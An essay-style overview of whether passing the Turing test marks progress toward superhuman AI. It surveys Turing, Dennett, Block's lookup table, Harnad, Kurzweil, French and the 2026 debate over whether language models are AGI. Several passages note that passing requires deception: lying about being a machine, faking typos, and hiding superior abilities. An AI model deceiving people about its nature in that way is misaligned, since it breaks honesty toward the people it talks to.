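# Is Passing as Human a Meaningful Milestone on the Way to Superhuman AI?

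## What the question asks

In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, under the name "imitation game", as a substitute for the question whether machines can think. It became the best-known milestone in artificial intelligence (AI). Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now pass the test under some conditions. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reports an experiment in which judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human. Researchers and companies also talk about a later and larger milestone, machines that outdo people at nearly everything.

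It is not obvious that passing as human has much to do with superhuman AI, since a machine passes by seeming like a person and a superhuman machine is by definition unlike one. Passing could still matter if open conversation is so demanding that any machine able to keep it up could do most other mental work too, or if machines have to learn what people can do before they can go further. Or there may be no connection, and passing may show a talent for impersonation that a superhuman machine could do without.

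### Turing's game and its later forms

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a parlour game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must decide which is which. The interrogator questions both and reads typed answers, so their voices don't give them away. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but saying that she is the woman does little good because the man can type the same thing. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would choose wrongly as often as before.

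Read literally, this has the machine impersonating a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, thinks that reading is unlikely, because the other player is a man later in the paper and because Turing in 1952 described the machine's task as pretending to be a man. Copeland thinks the purpose of the original parlour game is to set the pass mark. If interrogators choose wrongly in 30 of every 100 games between a man and a woman, a machine that misleads them equally often has done as well as the man. Other commentators take the pass mark from a forecast about the year 2000 that Turing made in the same paper, and others require the machine to fool judges at least half the time. In current usage, passing as human usually means something close to this last standard, with judges doing no better than chance at telling the machine from the person.

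In the three-party test, a judge talks to a person and a machine at once and must say which is the person. Turing also described a two-party form, with a single hidden witness. He compared it to the viva voce, an oral examination used to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), he proposed that a jury ask the questions. The jury would judge many times and would sometimes be questioning a real man.

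The philosopher Diane Proudfoot writes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that Turing saw a risk in the two-party test. Jurors who dread the embarrassment of mistaking a machine for a human may answer "machine" every time without proper thought. Including real men among the witnesses guards against this, because such jurors will get every one of the men wrong. The three-party test removes the temptation, because the judge knows that one witness is a machine and has to choose. But the machine's score then depends on its human opponent, and a dull or evasive opponent makes it easier for the machine to win.

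Turing also did not set a time limit for the game or say how many games a machine must play. On the radio, he said that a judge may ask "Anything" and that the machine may use "all sorts of tricks" to seem human, as Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. He also wanted jurors who were not experts on machines, and in his 1950 paper he made his forecast for an "average interrogator". Later tests have not always followed this. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, used a panel of experts and never awarded its grand prize before it ended in 2020, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Jannai and colleagues instead ran a large public version online in 2023, in which visitors chatted briefly with a hidden partner and then guessed whether it was human. The human player's incentives matter as well as the judge's. Turing's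 human player is supposed to help the interrogator, but a volunteer may be too bored to do so or may pretend to be a robot for fun.

All this makes "it passed the Turing test" a much vaguer claim than it sounds. *The Turing Test*, Graham Oppy and David Dowe's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats the test as a matter of degree, with an adjustable game length and required success rate. One short win against inexperienced judges should raise confidence in a machine's intelligence a little, and the next few games could easily undo that, while a long record of success against skilled interrogators and skilled human opponents should raise it a great deal.

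### Resembling people and performing as well as they do

Passing as human is easy to confuse with human-level performance, which means scoring as well as people on a task, whether or not the system behaves like a person.

A chess engine can be superhuman at its task without being human-like. In 1948, two years before "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing described a small version of the imitation game played over a chessboard. One person plays against both a chess program and a human opponent, and Turing thought this player might find it quite difficult to tell which was which. That was plausible while programs played like weak amateurs. Today's engines beat the world champion, and over a series of games their strength alone would give them away. An engineer who wanted one to pass would have to weaken it so that it made the kinds of mistakes people make.

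Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, is the opposite case. At a competition in 2014 it persuaded 33% of the judges that it was human, and news reports announced that a machine had passed the Turing test. Oppy and Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reply that the trial was very small and gives no reliable idea of how the program would do against an average interrogator. Still, the persona helped the program win votes because it lowered what judges expected. A boy writing in a foreign language has an excuse for clumsy sentences and for not knowing things. The program did not have to do anything better than a teenager can to mislead a third of the judges.

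A test of resemblance also rewards some abilities that an ordinary test of competence would not. Cameron Jones, one of the researchers behind the recent experiments with language models, said that for the models the Turing test is "a game about lying" in *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans*, published by his former university, UC San Diego. A system that answered every question correctly would lose as soon as it was asked whether it was a machine.

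### General intelligence and superintelligence

Two further terms describe what might lie beyond such tests. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on how many tasks must be included and on whether the system must match an average adult or an expert in each field, and these differences can move the date of AGI by many years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains ...". The chess engine does not qualify because it exceeds people in only one domain.

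Both definitions concern performance, and neither explicitly requires the system to resemble a person. But holding up one end of a human conversation is itself a cognitive task, and people are very good at it. If AGI means matching people at all cognitive tasks, then an AGI must be able to pass a Turing test, at least when it tries. If AGI means matching them at most tasks, impersonation could be among the exceptions. Bostrom's "virtually all" leaves the same gap, so a superintelligence by his definition could fail every Turing test. Part of the dispute over whether AGI has to pass therefore depends on whether the definition says "all" or "most".

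Being able to pass is also different from passing. Oppy and Dowe imagine a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie or take part in a pretence. It would lose the imitation game however capable it was, because it would not deny being a machine and the human player would.

### Three things "milestone" can mean

When people call the Turing test a milestone on the way to superhuman AI, they may be making any of three claims.

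People who call passing as human a milestone may mean that superhuman AI cannot be reached without it. If they are right, superhuman AI has not arrived as long as no machine can pass. Once a machine does pass, we can infer nothing more from the claim, because even if every route to superhuman AI includes a machine that can pass, plenty of shallow chatbots also pass without leading to superhuman AI.

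They may instead mean that a pass is sufficient evidence that a system is generally intelligent. This can be true even if many intelligent systems never pass. Copeland compares passing to breathing spontaneously, which shows that someone is alive, although a patient on a ventilator is alive too. A pass could also be excellent evidence but come too late to be a useful milestone, if machines had overtaken people in most fields years before any could chat like a person.

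Philosophers have often wanted more than evidence from the test, requiring that it be logically impossible for an unintelligent machine to pass. Shieber (2008), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calls it conventional wisdom in philosophy that the test fails by this standard. He contrasts this with the strong sense that only "orneriness" would make people deny the intelligence of a machine that really did pass a full-fledged test. The two attitudes can be reconciled, because someone can grant that an unintelligent machine might conceivably pass and still think it so improbable that a thorough pass ought to settle the matter in practice.

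The remaining possibility is that passing is a marker, an event whose date helps predict later events, whether or not it causes them. A marker needs only a reasonably steady relation in time to the events it predicts. Suppose the same growth in computing power and training data makes machines better at both sounding human and doing mathematics. Then the year they first pass helps predict the year they will outdo mathematicians, even if sounding human doesn't help with mathematics and passing proves nothing about the machine that passed. A necessary step can still be a useless marker. If the gap between passing as human and superhuman AI might as easily be two years as two hundred, knowing when machines first pass hardly narrows down when superhuman AI will arrive.

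### What Turing conceded

Turing addressed whether the test is necessary, though people who treat it as a hurdle that every thinking machine must clear tend to overlook his answer. He raised the objection that the game might weigh the odds too heavily against the machine, just as a man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. He asked whether a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does." Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and did not try to refute it. He replied only that it need not trouble anyone if someone does build a machine that plays the game well.

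So failing the game proves nothing. A machine may fail because it cannot think, or because it thinks in a way that stands out. Oppy and Dowe add that an intelligent being might fail because its way of life has too little in common with a human one, or because its language follows quite different conventions. Floridi and Chiriatti, in a 2020 article that Oppy and Dowe discuss, hold the reverse view, that a machine must pass to count as intelligent but that passing is not enough. Oppy and Dowe suspect that Floridi and Chiriatti have some other test in mind, and their own reading is clearly the better account of what Turing wrote in 1950.

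Turing granted that a thinking machine need not resemble a person, but he was writing about what should count as thinking. His argument does not settle how engineers will build such a machine, which is a question about engineering and history. If the only workable method turned out to be training a system on what people have said and done, machines might have to pass through a human-like stage on the way to a superhuman one, even though nothing in the concept of intelligence requires it.

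People take four positions on these questions. Some hold that conversation is so wide-ranging that a machine able to pass as human in it has proved its general intelligence. Others, closer to Turing's concession, hold that a machine can surpass people without being able to pass as a person. A third group expects machines to reach human level and keep improving without pause, so the period of equality will be brief and matter little in itself. A fourth group would drop the comparison because they think humans are the wrong measure of what AI can do.

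## The view that passing as human proves general intelligence

People who think that passing as human proves general intelligence rely on the breadth of conversation, which can turn to almost anything people know about. In a few minutes of typing, a judge can set a chess problem, paste in a faulty computer program, describe a patient's symptoms or ask why a joke is funny. The machine gets no advance notice of the questions, so it seems to need some competence in all these areas.

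René Descartes used the same idea in 1637 to argue that machines could not think. He held that no machine could give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said in its presence. He would probably have added that only thinking things can do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that he would have accepted the Turing test as a good test of his confidence about machines.

### A small sample of a large ability

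The American philosopher Daniel Dennett set out the modern argument in *Can Machines Think?*, a chapter first published in 1985. He wrote that Turing was relying on a "quick-probe assumption", which holds that nothing could win the imitation game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. If that is right, judges can infer those other abilities from a few minutes of conversation instead of testing each one.

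One of Dennett's sample questions uses a joke about an Irishman who finds a genie and is offered two wishes. He asks for a pint of Guinness, and the glass refills itself as he drinks. For his second wish, he asks for another one. The judge asks the machine to explain the story and say whether anything in it is funny or sad. A good answer depends much less on stored facts about genies than on knowing that a second bottomless glass is useless, that wishes are scarce, and that not everyone enjoys jokes about Irishmen and drink.

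Dennett also showed how a quick probe can fail. He proposed, half seriously, that a city is great if a visitor on a randomly chosen day can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. A place that offers all this almost certainly has the rest of what makes a city great. But if the chamber of commerce of Great Falls, Montana, heard about the test, it could hire some musicians, a few basketball players and a chef, rent a cheap Rembrandt, and pass. Dennett thought nobody could cheat the Turing test so easily, because the judge may ask anything, so a cheat has no short list of requirements to prepare for.

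Turing did not particularly want anyone to hold contests based on his test. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a message to an early online discussion group for AI researchers, passed on Dennett's complaint that people had misunderstood and misused the test. In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test*, a 2008 collection edited by Robert Epstein and others, Dennett called it a "conversation-stopper", meant to end quarrels about what thinking is. He granted, though, that the contests had taught people something. *Turing's Brainchild* likens the test's purpose to that of the net on a basketball hoop, which turns a delicate judgment into a result nobody can dispute.

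The Turing test can test for general intelligence only if judges use their freedom to ask anything. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's program PARRY, which imitated a paranoid patient, did well with psychiatrists who interviewed it as they would a patient. Its evasive answers could be put down to paranoia, much as Eugene Goostman's clumsy ones could be put down to his age and nationality, and psychiatrists taking a patient's history have little reason to test unrelated abilities such as chess. Dennett later distinguished "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing". Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, uses this distinction to explain why people disagree about whether language models have passed. Some users chat with a model without trying to catch it out, while experts test for the abilities they think intelligence requires.

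Turing's forecast for the year 2000 was closer to the friendly kind. He expected that average interrogators would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats whether such a machine has any level of thought as a separate question. Dennett's argument gives little reason to think it does, because five minutes with an average interrogator leaves most human abilities untested.

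An expert in the relevant field can find gaps that a casual interrogator would miss. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gives an example in a discussion on his blog, Leiter Reports, *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). He says that language models decide legal cases as law students do, by applying doctrine to the stated facts. Real judges sometimes decide on grounds of policy or political preference that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on the opinions isn't exposed to those grounds. Another contributor replied that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. Either way, a retired appeal judge could probably expose the gap in conversation where an average interrogator could not.

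To pass as human, a machine only has to answer as a person would, and most people cannot debug software or diagnose a rare disease. It can therefore claim ignorance of nearly every specialised subject without arousing suspicion. It cannot do the same with common sense, so a machine that passes under expert questioning has shown the competence of one ordinary adult. Passing would show competence in every field only if the human opponents were experts too, with a physician in one game and a mathematician in the next, so that "I don't know" counted against the machine. Even then, it would show only that the machine matches its opponents, because the game gives no credit for beating them.

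### Harnad's total Turing test

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad agreed that behaving indistinguishably from people is the right standard, but he thought conversation was too small a part of what people do. People also recognise faces, handle tools and find their way home. Around 1990 he proposed the total Turing test, which requires a robot to match people in everything they can do, with objects as well as with words. He also wanted the robot to be able to keep this up for a lifetime, so fooling someone for an evening would not be enough.

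Harnad's theoretical reason for adding a body to the test was that a program that only exchanges text could in principle work by shuffling symbols according to rules, with nothing to connect the word "cat" to any cat, while a robot has to pick out actual cats. He also doubted that engineers could build language separately from seeing and moving. If he was right, any machine that passes in conversation already has most of what the robot needs, and the typed test is better evidence of general intelligence than it seems. Language models are evidence against his view, at least for short conversations, because they learned to talk convincingly mainly from text, long before any robot could do the housework.

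### Kurzweil's step from equal to superior

None of this yet concerns superhuman AI. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil supplied the connection in books such as *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected a machine to pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, and bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that one would. He also expected any machine that passed to go beyond people soon afterwards, because it would combine human understanding with things that computers already do better. The inference has roughly these premises:

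- A machine that passes a demanding test has a human command of language and the understanding that goes with it.
- It also has a computer's speed and exact memory, and one machine can copy what it has learned to another, whereas a person has to teach the next person from scratch.
- These advantages add to its understanding, so that the machine can, for example, read and use far more of what people have written than any person could.

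Ordinary computing is supposed to be enough for this inference. It doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, although Kurzweil also expected machines to improve themselves.

Kurzweil's inference depends mainly on the claim that a pass shows human understanding. Hardly anyone disputes the speed, memory and copying, and language models had all three before they could pass. When judges took GPT-4.5 for the human, it could already write faster than any person, draw on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and run in many copies at once, yet it was not superhuman at most intellectual work. Making it a thousand times faster would have produced the same mistakes sooner. Speed and copying multiply the ability a model already has, so it matters how much ability a pass reveals, and a pass in a short, friendly chat reveals much less than the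 inference requires.

Kurzweil's inference may also count the same advantage twice. One contributor at Leiter Reports complained that language models have data, memory and energy that no person has, and compared crediting them with human-level intelligence to firing a projectile from a cannon and claiming to have achieved flight. Fairness aside, if a machine had to read thousands of times more than a person to equal one, its capacity for reading has already helped make it equal and can't be counted again as a reason it will be superior. Speed and copying would still help, so this objection weakens Kurzweil's inference but doesn't defeat it.

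### The claim that general intelligence is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argue from behaviour that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards (Chen, Belkin et al., 2026). By this they mean that the models can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

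They ask for the same kind of evidence that we accept about each other. We infer that a colleague understands something from what the colleague says and does, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that "the same applies to artificial systems". Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for all the evidence. On this approach, no single test is decisive, and there is no exact threshold to cross.

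Erika Johnson's article for the University of California describes three tiers into which Chen and colleagues sort the evidence. The lowest, the Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level would require revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say that the best current models have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would be unfair because hardly any human reaches it. Chen says that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too."

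Their "Turing-test level" is far easier than the test Dennett had in mind. It requires adequate conversation, which is what a friendly judge looks for, and most of their case rests on the expert tier, where nobody has to mistake the machine for a person. They also say that similarity to people is inessential, and that generally intelligent systems need not "understand human cultural references" (quoted by the philosopher Edward Feser in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, 2026). A machine that didn't understand them would lose the imitation game in minutes. Chen and colleagues therefore treat passing as human as one early piece of evidence among many, and would credit general intelligence to a machine that had never passed.

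### Replies to Chen and colleagues

Several critics attack the definition. Feser calls it circular, because a "cognitive" task usually means one that takes intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad to separate intelligence from imitation, much as a miner who defined gold as a yellow metal would mistake other yellow metals for gold. In his view, computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, so they can at best simulate intelligence. He compares them to stage magicians, whom we know from their methods to be doing no real magic, however good the trick. If Feser is right, no performance could show that a machine is intelligent, but machines might still outdo people at science or engineering.

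Commenting at Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out what seems to be an inconsistency in Chen and colleagues' argument. They base their definition of AGI on the tasks humans can do, but dismiss the objection that some of those tasks need a body as human-centred bias. They argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it answered questions well by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Story replies that such an alien might well be intelligent and still not meet their definition of AGI, because it could not do some of the things people do. Under a definition like theirs, Harnad's robot test is fairer than a test conducted only by text.

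Human-level intelligence may also not be a single thing. *Turing cycles*, a blog post on the article, describes it as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the title question is yes in one sense and no in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Such unevenness is also a problem for Dennett's quick probe. A blood sample is informative because blood is well mixed, and a few questions can similarly be informative about a person because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can solve advanced mathematics problems can nearly always do school arithmetic, so one ability is good evidence of the other. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes language models that outperform people on advanced problems but sometimes fail elementary ones. Impressive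 answers from such models are weaker evidence of abilities the judge didn't test.

Conversation is a particularly poor test of whether a machine would find anything worth doing if left alone, because the judge asks and the machine answers. Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and give the example of the Oracle of Delphi, which speaks accurately but only when a visitor consults it. A contributor at Leiter Reports objects that nobody has specified the task in an unfamiliar situation, so a general intelligence must be able to work out what is worth doing. The objection is good if general intelligence means the ability to replace a scientist or a manager, but weaker if it means the ability to answer nearly any question.

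Other critics think we know too much about how language models work to judge them by their behaviour. Vannacci (2026) says in a letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind*, that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as black boxes when only the human mind is one. Engineers built the models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and he thinks this mechanism explains their behaviour without any appeal to understanding. In his view, someone would have to show that the mechanism cannot fully account for what a system does to establish that it is AGI.

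This standard seems too strict. If neuroscientists explained everything people do in terms of neurons, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. By Vannacci's standard, a machine that its builders fully understood could never count as intelligent, whatever it did. Next-token prediction also describes what the early training rewards, but doesn't specify what a model computes to predict well. Johnson reports that Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature article with three others, says researchers do not understand why they succeeded.

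In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that AGI originally meant robust competence in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened it to mean success on tests. Developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on close imitations. Success on a test also doesn't reveal how the system achieved it. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that pigeons trained to pick out photographs containing people could do so with photographs they had never seen, but this doesn't mean that pigeons can reason flexibly about people.

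The most relevant evidence from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is a comparison of how people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the material flagged the uncertainty. This shows, as the researchers argue, that similar outputs can hide different processes. It also shows that behaviour can reveal the differences when someone asks about confidence and reasons as well as verdicts. A determined judge in a Turing test could have asked the same questions, so the finding is a better argument against easy tests than against judging by behaviour at all.

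They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That figure depends partly on how quickly firms reorganise their work, so it is weak evidence of how capable the systems are. Their list of weaknesses, such as difficulty with long chains of reasoning, describes models as of early 2026 and will soon be out of date.

### Does a pass teach anything about AI?

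*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) came out a few months before the exchange in Nature and defends Turing himself. Gonçalves blames much of the test's bad reputation on the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whose 1966 program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist with scripted prompts. Weizenbaum wanted to know how little machinery it takes for people to see intelligence that isn't there, whereas Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn enough to imitate what people regard as intelligence. On Gonçalves's reading, a machine qualifies for Turing's test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. He quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing said that arranging a machine's education to produce an intended result would be "a gross form of cheating".

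Such a rule would answer the Great Falls problem, because it bars anyone from building a system specifically to pass the test. Turing probably did not hold it. In the 1950 paper he describes a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes deliberate arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator, and on the radio he allowed the machine all sorts of tricks. The rule may still be useful to anyone who wants to treat a pass as evidence. A pass by a general-purpose system without special preparation is stronger evidence than a pass by a system whose makers spent years making it seem human.

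Gonçalves also disputes the criticism that passing teaches us nothing about AI. He credits it with two discoveries. Learning systems improve in characteristic ways once their data and computing power exceed certain thresholds, as Turing had guessed they might, and machines can master language by learning patterns of use, without hand-written rules. Both are important, but researchers discovered them by building language models and could have done so without staging an imitation game. He is more persuasive when he asks who, before these systems existed, would have said that learning and using a language takes no intelligence. Once a machine can do a task, people tend to decide that the task never needed intelligence. But some of them may have a good reason for changing their minds, because they learned that the task can be done in a way they had not imagined.

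### Block's lookup table

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass as human without being intelligent. Suppose a test lasts an hour. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing, so in principle a team of programmers could write down every one in which the machine's side is sensible. Each time the judge types, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would pass any one-hour test without working anything out, because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

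A small calculation shows how big the list would have to be. Take a vocabulary of 20,000 words and an exchange of only 100 words. Each position can hold any of the 20,000 words, so the number of possible strings is

20,000¹⁰⁰ = (2 × 10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰.

The programmers could leave out nearly all of the strings because they are gibberish, but too many would remain. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ strings of a hundred words, or a hundred billion billion for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. An hour's conversation runs to thousands of words, so it would require far more strings.

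Dennett and others reply that no physical system could pass by reciting answers from a table. Shieber, who treats the test as an interactive proof, argues from the limited size of the universe that a machine that keeps passing must be producing its answers by some more compact and general method. For practical purposes, this is a strong reply. If a real machine passed as human for hours while skilled judges asked it new questions, we could reasonably dismiss the possibility that it was a table.

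The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the Nature article at Daily Nous, thinks that the reply misses the point. Once we grant that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, he says, how large it must be is an open question, and he takes language models as proof that it can be much smaller than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. But Maudlin is right about the inference from behaviour to intelligence. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance until she learns that the shop also stocks convincing fakes. Similarly, an inference to the best explanation has to take all the evidence into account, including how a machine came to give its answers.

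Block's machine therefore shows that intelligence cannot consist in passing, and that anyone who treats a pass as proof is assuming something about how the machine produced its answers. That assumption is safe when the test is long and the questions are new, because the table of answers would be too large to build. It is much less safe in a five-minute chat, where judges tend to ask the same few things and a machine trained on millions of human conversations may have seen good answers to most of them. Dennett's joke about the genie has been in print since 1985, so a chatbot's good explanation of it today could come from understanding the joke or from training on text that explains it.

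## The view that a machine can surpass people without passing as one

Block's lookup table passes as human without being intelligent. Other critics of the Turing test raise the opposite case, a machine far more capable than people that any judge could identify as a machine within a minute. They deny that AI must pass as human before it can become superhuman, and some think engineers who try to make machines pass are wasting their time.

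### Birds and aeroplanes

The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made this case to their own field in 1995, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*. Treating the imitation game as a serious research goal, they argued that a winning program would have to monitor the impression it was making, answer accusations of sounding mechanical, and conceal anything it did better than a person. One program that won the Loebner Prize sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford thought this was clever, but they did not want their field to be about building "an artificial con artist".

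They also complained that the game cannot measure partial success. A man who fails to seem feminine in a tenth of what he says will lose Turing's original parlour game almost every time, so the result doesn't show how close he came. This criticism is too strong for the modern test, because the share of judges who choose wrongly can rise gradually.

Hayes and Ford expected a machine assembled from the most useful AI techniques to fail to pass as human because it would be "both far too good and far too bad". It would be very fast and accomplished at some things and oddly inept at others. Engineers could disguise its inhuman talents, which Hayes and Ford compared to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

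For centuries, people who wanted to fly copied birds. Hayes and Ford consider this reasonable, because nobody knew how birds stayed up, and copying as much as possible was a way to find out which parts mattered. Even the beak might have been essential for stability. The Wright brothers succeeded by treating power, lift, stability and control as separate problems and solving them with whatever worked, including box kites, launch catapults and vertical fins. Aeroplanes can now fly at three times the speed of sound, but they can't land on a branch or scoop a fish out of the sea. "No aircraft will pass the Turing Test for flight," Hayes and Ford wrote. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same point in their standard AI textbook, joking that aeronautical engineers don't try to build machines that could fool pigeons.

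*Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* (Whitby, 1997; first published as a chapter in 1996) adds that the Wrights did better than their rivals because they experimented more thoroughly and did not rush to build aircraft on incomplete theory. Whitby thinks AI needs an equivalent of aerodynamics, an account of intelligence that mentions neither humans nor machines. In his view, the Turing test let researchers put off looking for one because it seemed to offer a way to build intelligent machines without first understanding intelligence.

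The comparison with flight is a good argument against the claim that a machine must pass as human before it can surpass people. Aeroplanes surpassed birds at crossing oceans without closely resembling them. Convincing imitations of birds came much later, if at all. The German company Festo demonstrated a flapping robot modelled on a herring gull in 2011, more than a century after the Wrights' first powered flight.

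The analogy with flight is less helpful as a guide to how engineers will build superhuman AI. The Wrights could judge their machine by whether it carried a pilot through the air, without comparing it to a bird. Nobody has an equally clear criterion for general intelligence, so people keep returning to the human example. A machine that teaches, negotiates or treats patients also has to understand people, even if nobody mistakes it for a person, whereas an airliner doesn't need to understand birds.

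Language models also complicate this view, because they learned from an enormous record of what people have written, which is closer to copying the bird than to anything the Wrights did. Hayes and Ford allow for this, since they accept that copying makes sense while nobody knows which features matter. Whitby, more dismissive, doubted that success in the imitation game could emerge just from computers with enough memory and performance, and he thought machines would probably never achieve it. Machines have since passed under some conditions, and greater computing power contributed a lot. Whitby's prediction was therefore wrong, but he may still be right that machines didn't need to pass.

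### Questions that depend on a human life

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French agreed with Dennett that anything able to pass a thorough test would be intelligent. But he argued that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass one, so a highly intelligent machine might fail.

French imagined an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers try to define flight, but moving through the air would include a thrown pebble, and staying up would include a balloon. They decide to certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Jets, helicopters, bats and hummingbirds would all fail this test. The philosophers admit that failing doesn't prove something can't fly, but their test detects only flight like that of the local seagulls. French thought the Turing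 test similarly detects only human-like intelligence.

According to French, a judge can tell a machine from a person by asking what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime. For example, people recognise the word "butter" faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". The judge could measure this effect in a group of people the day before the test, give the same words to both witnesses, the person and the machine, and identify the human as the one whose reaction times were closer to the group's.

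The judge can also ask for ratings, such as how good "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most people find it rather sweet for the bear, perhaps because it recalls "snugly" and "cuddly", but hopeless for the star. A machine can't look the answer up because the word doesn't exist. The judge can also use ordinary words and ask how good pens are as weapons or dry leaves are as hiding places.

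French argued that the organisers of a test couldn't ban such questions as unfair without banning most of the questions worth asking. Intelligence involves seeing how one thing resembles another, and people's judgments of resemblance depend on the same associations. The body also affects these associations, so a being exactly like us but with eyes on its knees would have different associations with crawling, long trousers and crowded hallways. French (2000) therefore argued in *Peeking behind the screen* that a judge could use typed questions to detect physical differences that the screen is supposed to conceal.

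The computer scientist Peter Turney tried some of French's questions on a program with no body and very little intelligence. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, turned them into queries for AltaVista, a search engine that indexed about 350 million English web pages. To rate "Flugly" as a teddy bear's name, he counted the pages that mentioned teddy bears and worked out what fraction of them had a word beginning with "Flu" close to "bear". He did the same for a glamorous actress and for an accountant in a film:

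- Actress: 1 / 12,216 ≈ 0.00008
- Accountant: 4 / 21,682 ≈ 0.00018
- Teddy bear: 421 / 508,833 ≈ 0.00083

Turney then rescaled these fractions to run from 1 to 10, which gave the actress 1, the accountant 2 and the bear 10. French had predicted the same order. The program also rated coconut shells as better musical instruments than radios, and radios as better than banana peels. The people Turney asked informally found this ranking sensible.

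This is weak evidence that a machine could get through a long series of such questions. The scale always gave one item in each group of three a 1 and another a 10, so the result is mostly the order of the items, and a random order has a one in six chance of being right. The only match for the actress was a page about a milk advertising campaign that contained the word "Fluid". A wet bath towel and a hospital corridor both scored 5 for smell only because the search found no page describing either as nice or bad.

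Turney was right that human associations leave traces in text and that a program can pick up some of them without a body. Language models do this on a far larger scale. Turney agreed with French that the Turing test demands too much resemblance to people, and disagreed only about whether lacking a body would keep a machine from passing.

French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, conceded that huge collections of data would let computers answer many questions about people's reactions and feelings, but he thought some would always be out of reach. One involves putting both palms together, folding the two middle fingers down until their knuckles touch, and then trying to separate each of the other pairs of fingers. The ring fingers won't come apart. Anyone with normal hands can discover this in a few seconds, while a computer has to find a description of it or work it out from anatomy.

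French admitted that someone might have described this particular experiment online, but expected thousands of other quirks to remain undescribed. Whether they do depends on how much of human life people have written down, so his argument no longer rules out in principle that a disembodied machine could pass. But GPT-4.5's success against human judges does not refute him, because those judges did not have reaction times and ratings collected the day before.

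### The ordinary person as the target

To pass, a machine also has to copy human mistakes. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) points out that it has to match a normal person, not an exceptional one, and normal people get things wrong. Turing seems to have intended this. Kabbach quotes him telling colleagues at Bell Laboratories in 1943 that he was after "just a mediocre brain", like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company.

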